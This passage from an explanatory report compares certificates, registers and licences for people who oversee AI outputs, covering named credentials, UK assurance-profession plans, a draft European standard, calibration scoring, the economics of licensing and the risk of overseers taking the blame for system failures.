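Five of the credentials below come from professional associations. IEEE, an engineering association, offers CertifAIEd, which covers IEEE's own framework for AI ethics. The IAPP, an association that began with privacy specialists, offers the AI Governance Professional certificate (AIGP). ISACA, whose members include many IT auditors, launched its Advanced in AI Audit credential (AAIA) in 2025. *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that ISACA is also taking applications for a trial version of an AI governance credential that it plans to launch in early 2027.

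The UK's Institute of Science and Technology (IST) runs a register for AI practitioners, which it describes in *Guidance and Standards for AI Practitioner Competence and Commitment* (2023). The US government's NICCS catalogue of cybersecurity training lists *Certified Human-AI Oversight Professional (CHAIOP)*, a course from the training company Tonex.

The AIGP and AAIA rows describe those credentials as they stood in 2025.

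| Credential | Audience | Entry requirements | Examination | Renewal | Must candidates find errors in a system's output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Developers, policymakers, and staff in risk, law, quality or human resources | One year's work experience with AI, and a paid course | An exam after the course | Every three years | No such task listed |
| IAPP AIGP | Staff in governance, privacy, law and compliance | None | 100 multiple-choice questions | Every two years, with further training | No |
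| ISACA AAIA | Experienced auditors | An audit credential, such as ISACA's own CISA | 90 multiple-choice questions | Further training every year | No |
| ISACA AI governance | Professionals who govern AI | In trial phase | In trial phase | In trial phase | In trial phase |
| IST register | People who work with AI or data science, including project managers | CV, certificates, two referees and a record of professional development | None listed | Annual report on professional development | No, but the criteria include identifying misleading output |
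| CHAIOP | Anyone | None | None listed | None listed | No such task listed |

A multiple-choice examination can show that someone knows what automation bias is or which law applies to a hiring system. That knowledge is valuable for someone who writes an organisation's AI policy. But an overseer needs to notice problems without being prompted, and this format doesn't test that skill because the questions already identify the issue to consider.

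The register comes closest to covering the right subject matter. Even at the lowest of its three levels, applicants should understand that output can be misleading, actively search for deviations from what they expect, and be able to test models in multiple ways. But they demonstrate this with documents and referees. A referee cannot report how many errors an applicant misses if nobody has counted them, even if she knows far more about the applicant's work than an examiner could learn in a day.

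Candidates for the CertifAIEd examination must also pay for a preparatory course from IEEE or one of its training partners. With self-study, the total is $1,198 for IEEE members and $1,448 for others. A compulsory course does not fit well with the idea of separating training from certification. IEEE could fairly reply that no equivalent course exists, since the examination covers IEEE's own framework. But that also shows how specific the certificate is to one framework.

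CHAIOP's learning objectives include analysing the role of human operators and evaluating methods of human-AI collaboration. NICCS says it does not own the courses in its government catalogue, and a listing there is not an endorsement. An employer who sees "certified" on a CV should therefore ask what the holder had to do to earn the title.

The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's technology ministry (DSIT), reports that the quality of existing certificates in AI assurance is difficult to judge. AI assurance is the work of measuring and reporting how trustworthy AI systems are. No organisation accredited by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) issued any of these certificates.

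### Plans for new professions

The roadmap compared three ways to improve the assurance market: certifying or registering individuals, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting their firms. DSIT thought the first had the greatest potential in the near term, but that it might be premature to set up a regulated profession immediately, because the boundaries of the work were unclear and it lacked supporting training. Firms that audit AI mostly trained their own staff, partly because few courses had practical value for auditors.

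In June 2026, the government launched a consortium to lay the foundations of the AI assurance profession. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads the consortium, whose members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution and the Ada Lovelace Institute. In its first year, the consortium is due to produce a framework of skills and competencies, a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, and requirements for the information that assurance providers need. A certification scheme would come later, and techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* names AI auditing as the likely starting point.

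These plans cover people who assess systems for a client, not the radiologist who signs a report on one scan, though the skills overlap. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports a speech in which the deputy president of BCS described a survey of its members. Members listed the judgment to question what an AI system produces among the skills that organisations lacked, and four in five wanted some form of recognised ethical training or certification. The survey is evidence of demand, but it doesn't show that certified people do better work. BCS also has an interest in the result because it may end up running the register.

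Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, interviewed 15 people who worked in AI assurance, standards or training. The interviewees agreed that assurance professionals need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each they need and who should certify them. The researchers conclude that certification is "not a silver bullet", partly because interviewees were concerned that certified people might still work in different ways and assurance might work no better.

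*Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (CEN, 2025), a draft European standard known as prEN 18274, sets out the competences for a job related to AI oversight and is meant to serve as the basis for a certification scheme. Consultation on the draft closed in December 2025, and publication is planned for July 2027. The ethicist it describes is mainly an adviser who identifies ethical problems and helps people discuss them, while the organisation's leaders make the final decision. A certified ethicist would not automatically be a suitable overseer, because someone who can only advise lacks the power to stop the system.

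The draft also sets no levels of proficiency. Ethicists would demonstrate their knowledge through qualifications and experience, and their skills by showing they can carry out the relevant tasks, but whoever builds the certification scheme will have to decide how well they must perform each task.

Chraibi Kaadoud's proposal would also require overseers to notice their own over-reliance. A questionnaire would be a poor test of this, since people recognise it only partly. A better test would ask candidates how confident they are in each judgment and compare their answers with the results. One common measure is the Brier score:

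Brier score = average of (stated confidence − result)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a candidate's stated confidence and the result, which is 1 if the judgment was right and 0 if it was wrong, so a lower score is better. Suppose two candidates each judge ten outputs and get seven right. One states 95% confidence for all ten and scores 0.27. The other states 90% for the seven she got right and 40% for the three she got wrong, and scores about 0.06. Only the second candidate would have known which cases to pass to a colleague. An examiner could add this measure to a test with seeded errors with almost no extra work. It could not replace the test, because someone can know that she is often wrong and still miss the errors.

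### Certificate, register or licence

Employers can choose people who hold a voluntary certificate but may also hire others. A register is a public list, and what it shows about the people on it varies. The one that the UK consortium is considering might show only that a person has agreed to follow a code of ethics, unless the consortium ties entry to its skills framework. A register is still useful if it has a way to remove people, because employers can then check that a certificate is still valid. A licence is the strictest of the three, because nobody may do the work without it.

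One proposal would require an "AI driver's licence" of everyone who uses an advanced AI system, provisionally defined as any system the EU AI Act classes as high-risk. An international body such as ISO would set the requirements, independent organisations would run the courses and examinations, and governments would audit them. Companies that offer such systems would have to check that users held the licence. Study and examination would take an estimated five to twelve hours, probably online, and a single licence would preferably cover all systems.

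The licence's main purpose is to prevent misuse, which it might do by making users identifiable and teaching them some ethics. It would be a weak guarantee of competent oversight. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of training and still scored 14 points lower when ChatGPT made errors. A single licence would also set the same requirements for a radiologist and a recruiter, who need to know different things.

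Critics of licensing say it keeps people out of work and raises prices, and research on other occupations largely supports them. A 2015 White House review found that licensing raised prices by 3% to 16%, while stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only 2 of the 12 studies that examined the relationship. Farronato and colleagues later found that stricter licensing rules in an online market for home repairs were associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with greater customer satisfaction.

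One exception is American midwifery in the early twentieth century, when some states began to require licences and others did not. Anderson and colleagues estimated that licensing midwives reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%. Midwifery probably differed from home repairs because mistakes could be fatal, patients could not easily judge a midwife's skill, and many midwives lacked basic knowledge that training could supply.

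Like midwifery, some AI oversight meets the first two conditions. A patient doesn't choose who checks the scan software, and a rejected job applicant may never learn that anyone was supposed to check the score. These similarities are the best argument for a licence. The third condition is more doubtful, because it is unclear whether the available training makes overseers much better at catching errors.

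A licence also makes the quality of the test more important. An employer can weigh a low score on a voluntary test against the person's other work, but someone who fails a licensing test loses the job. PERFORMS scores only weakly predicted how many cancers mammogram readers found in practice, and a short test can fail about half of the candidates who catch 95% of errors. Licensing could even make oversight worse. If ten overseers have five minutes for each output and three lose their licences, the other seven will have three and a half minutes for each output until replacements arrive.

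Another worry is that officials would write arbitrary requirements, or that established companies would use a licence to keep out competitors. Certifiers could reduce this risk by publishing the job analysis, putting people affected by the system on the committee, and showing that the pass mark separates good overseers from poor ones. An examination that mostly requires candidates to recite approved principles would deserve the criticism.

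For most AI systems, a voluntary certificate is therefore the better choice at present. A legal requirement makes sense for a few jobs where a missed error can kill or ruin someone, safety depends on the overseer, and a test exists that predicts how well the overseer will perform. Licensed professionals already do many of these jobs. A regulator could add an endorsement to a radiologist's medical licence for the software she oversees, which would be cheaper than creating a new profession. It could exempt patients who oversee their own insulin pumps.

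### General skills and particular systems

A general certificate transfers more easily between employers, and more people will want it. It can cover what every overseer needs to know, including how to find evidence that did not come from the system and why a convincing explanation may be weak evidence. But someone with these skills may still not know that a particular product mistakes calcium for blood. A certificate for a specific system covers that kind of knowledge, as a pilot's type rating does for a type of aircraft, but it is of little use to an employer who uses a different system.

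Groves and colleagues recommend separating the competences that apply to all AI systems from those that apply to specialised settings, and certifying people in modular "tracks". Assessing AI in finance requires different expertise from assessing it on social media. For overseers, the modules could be organised first by domain and then by system. A radiologist would need little teaching in reading scans, so her assessment could concentrate on the software's errors.

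Modules also help answer the objection that models change faster than standards. prEN 18274 is due to be published almost two years after its draft appeared, and developers may release several generations of models in that time. CEN describes the standard's competences as "durable", meaning they should stay valid as the technology changes. That seems right for ethical reasoning or the habit of going back to original records, but it cannot be right for a list of the errors a system tends to make, because an update can change those overnight.

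Certification in durable skills should last longer than certification in the details of a particular system. Suppose a full test has 200 cases at five minutes each, or about 17 hours in total, and the supplier updates its model every four months. Over three years, an overseer who took the full test at the start and after each of eight updates would spend about 150 hours on it. Taking the full test once and a two-hour module after each update would take her about 33 hours.

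A two-hour module has room for 24 cases, perhaps 14 with errors and 10 without. That is enough to show that someone has no idea how the new version fails, but too few for a fair decision about her career. If she fails, the certifier should give her a longer test before withdrawing her certification. The module also has to use errors that the new version makes, few of which may be known in the first weeks after an update. During that time, the employer could have a second person check the most serious cases.

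### Who takes the blame

A certificate can harm the person who holds it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where a highly automated system fails and a person who had little control over it takes the blame. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In Elish's analogy, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her examples include the operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Air France 447.

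A later case fits the description well. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator behind the wheel, had been looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board named her inattention as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed the risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little about automation complacency, which is similar to automation bias. The software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash but never correctly predicted her path. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

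Vasquez was at fault for not watching the road. But Uber had given her a task that people do badly, and had earlier cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A certificate would have made her look even more to blame, because the company could have cited it as proof that she knew what to do.

Ben Green makes a broader version of this objection in a 2022 paper. He reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argues that these policies give false reassurance and let governments and vendors avoid responsibility for faulty systems. He proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show that any oversight it relies on works.

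Green's objection is strong against certificates that only record training, because a company could buy them for all its staff and go on using a system that nobody can oversee. The objection is weaker against a performance test, because the results could show that even well-prepared people miss too many errors. If only 3 of a company's 20 trained overseers pass, the task is probably too hard, and the company has evidence that it should change the system or stop using it. For the test to have this effect, somebody outside the company has to see the results of those who failed as well as those who passed.

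A certificate can also protect its holder if it comes with a duty to refuse. An engineer who declines to seal a plan can point to her profession's rules, and her manager knows this. A code of conduct for overseers could forbid them to approve outputs they have had no chance to check. The rule would need legal protection, because it would help only if employers could not easily dismiss people for following it. Courts and investigators could also help by first examining what the employer and developer did, and then what the overseer missed.

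### Certified people without time or authority

A certificate cannot give an overseer a working override or the time to use it. Suppose an overseer passes a certification test that allows five minutes per case, and her employer then gives her 400 outputs to approve in a seven-hour shift. Even without breaks, she has only 63 seconds for each, and her certificate doesn't show how well she works at that pace.

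The certifier could deal with part of this by defining the certificate's scope. The certificate could name the test conditions, including the time per case, the records the candidate could consult and the actions she could take. It would not cover a job that offered much less, and an employer could not honestly cite it as evidence of competent oversight in that job. An employer with a faster queue could ask for a test at that speed and would learn how many errors people miss at that pace.

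Someone also has to check how overseers work in practice. An organisation can already have its AI management system certified under another standard, ISO/IEC 42001, and in 2025 UKAS was running a pilot to accredit the bodies that issue the certificates. Their auditors examine policies, responsibilities and records. They could also compare the number of outputs each overseer approves with the hours she works, and look for cases where a manager reversed her decision to reject an output. DSIT warns that certifying processes can be slow and expensive, and that it makes later changes harder. An employer can get much of the same information more cheaply from its own logs, where approvals a few seconds apart suggest that outputs are not being reviewed properly.
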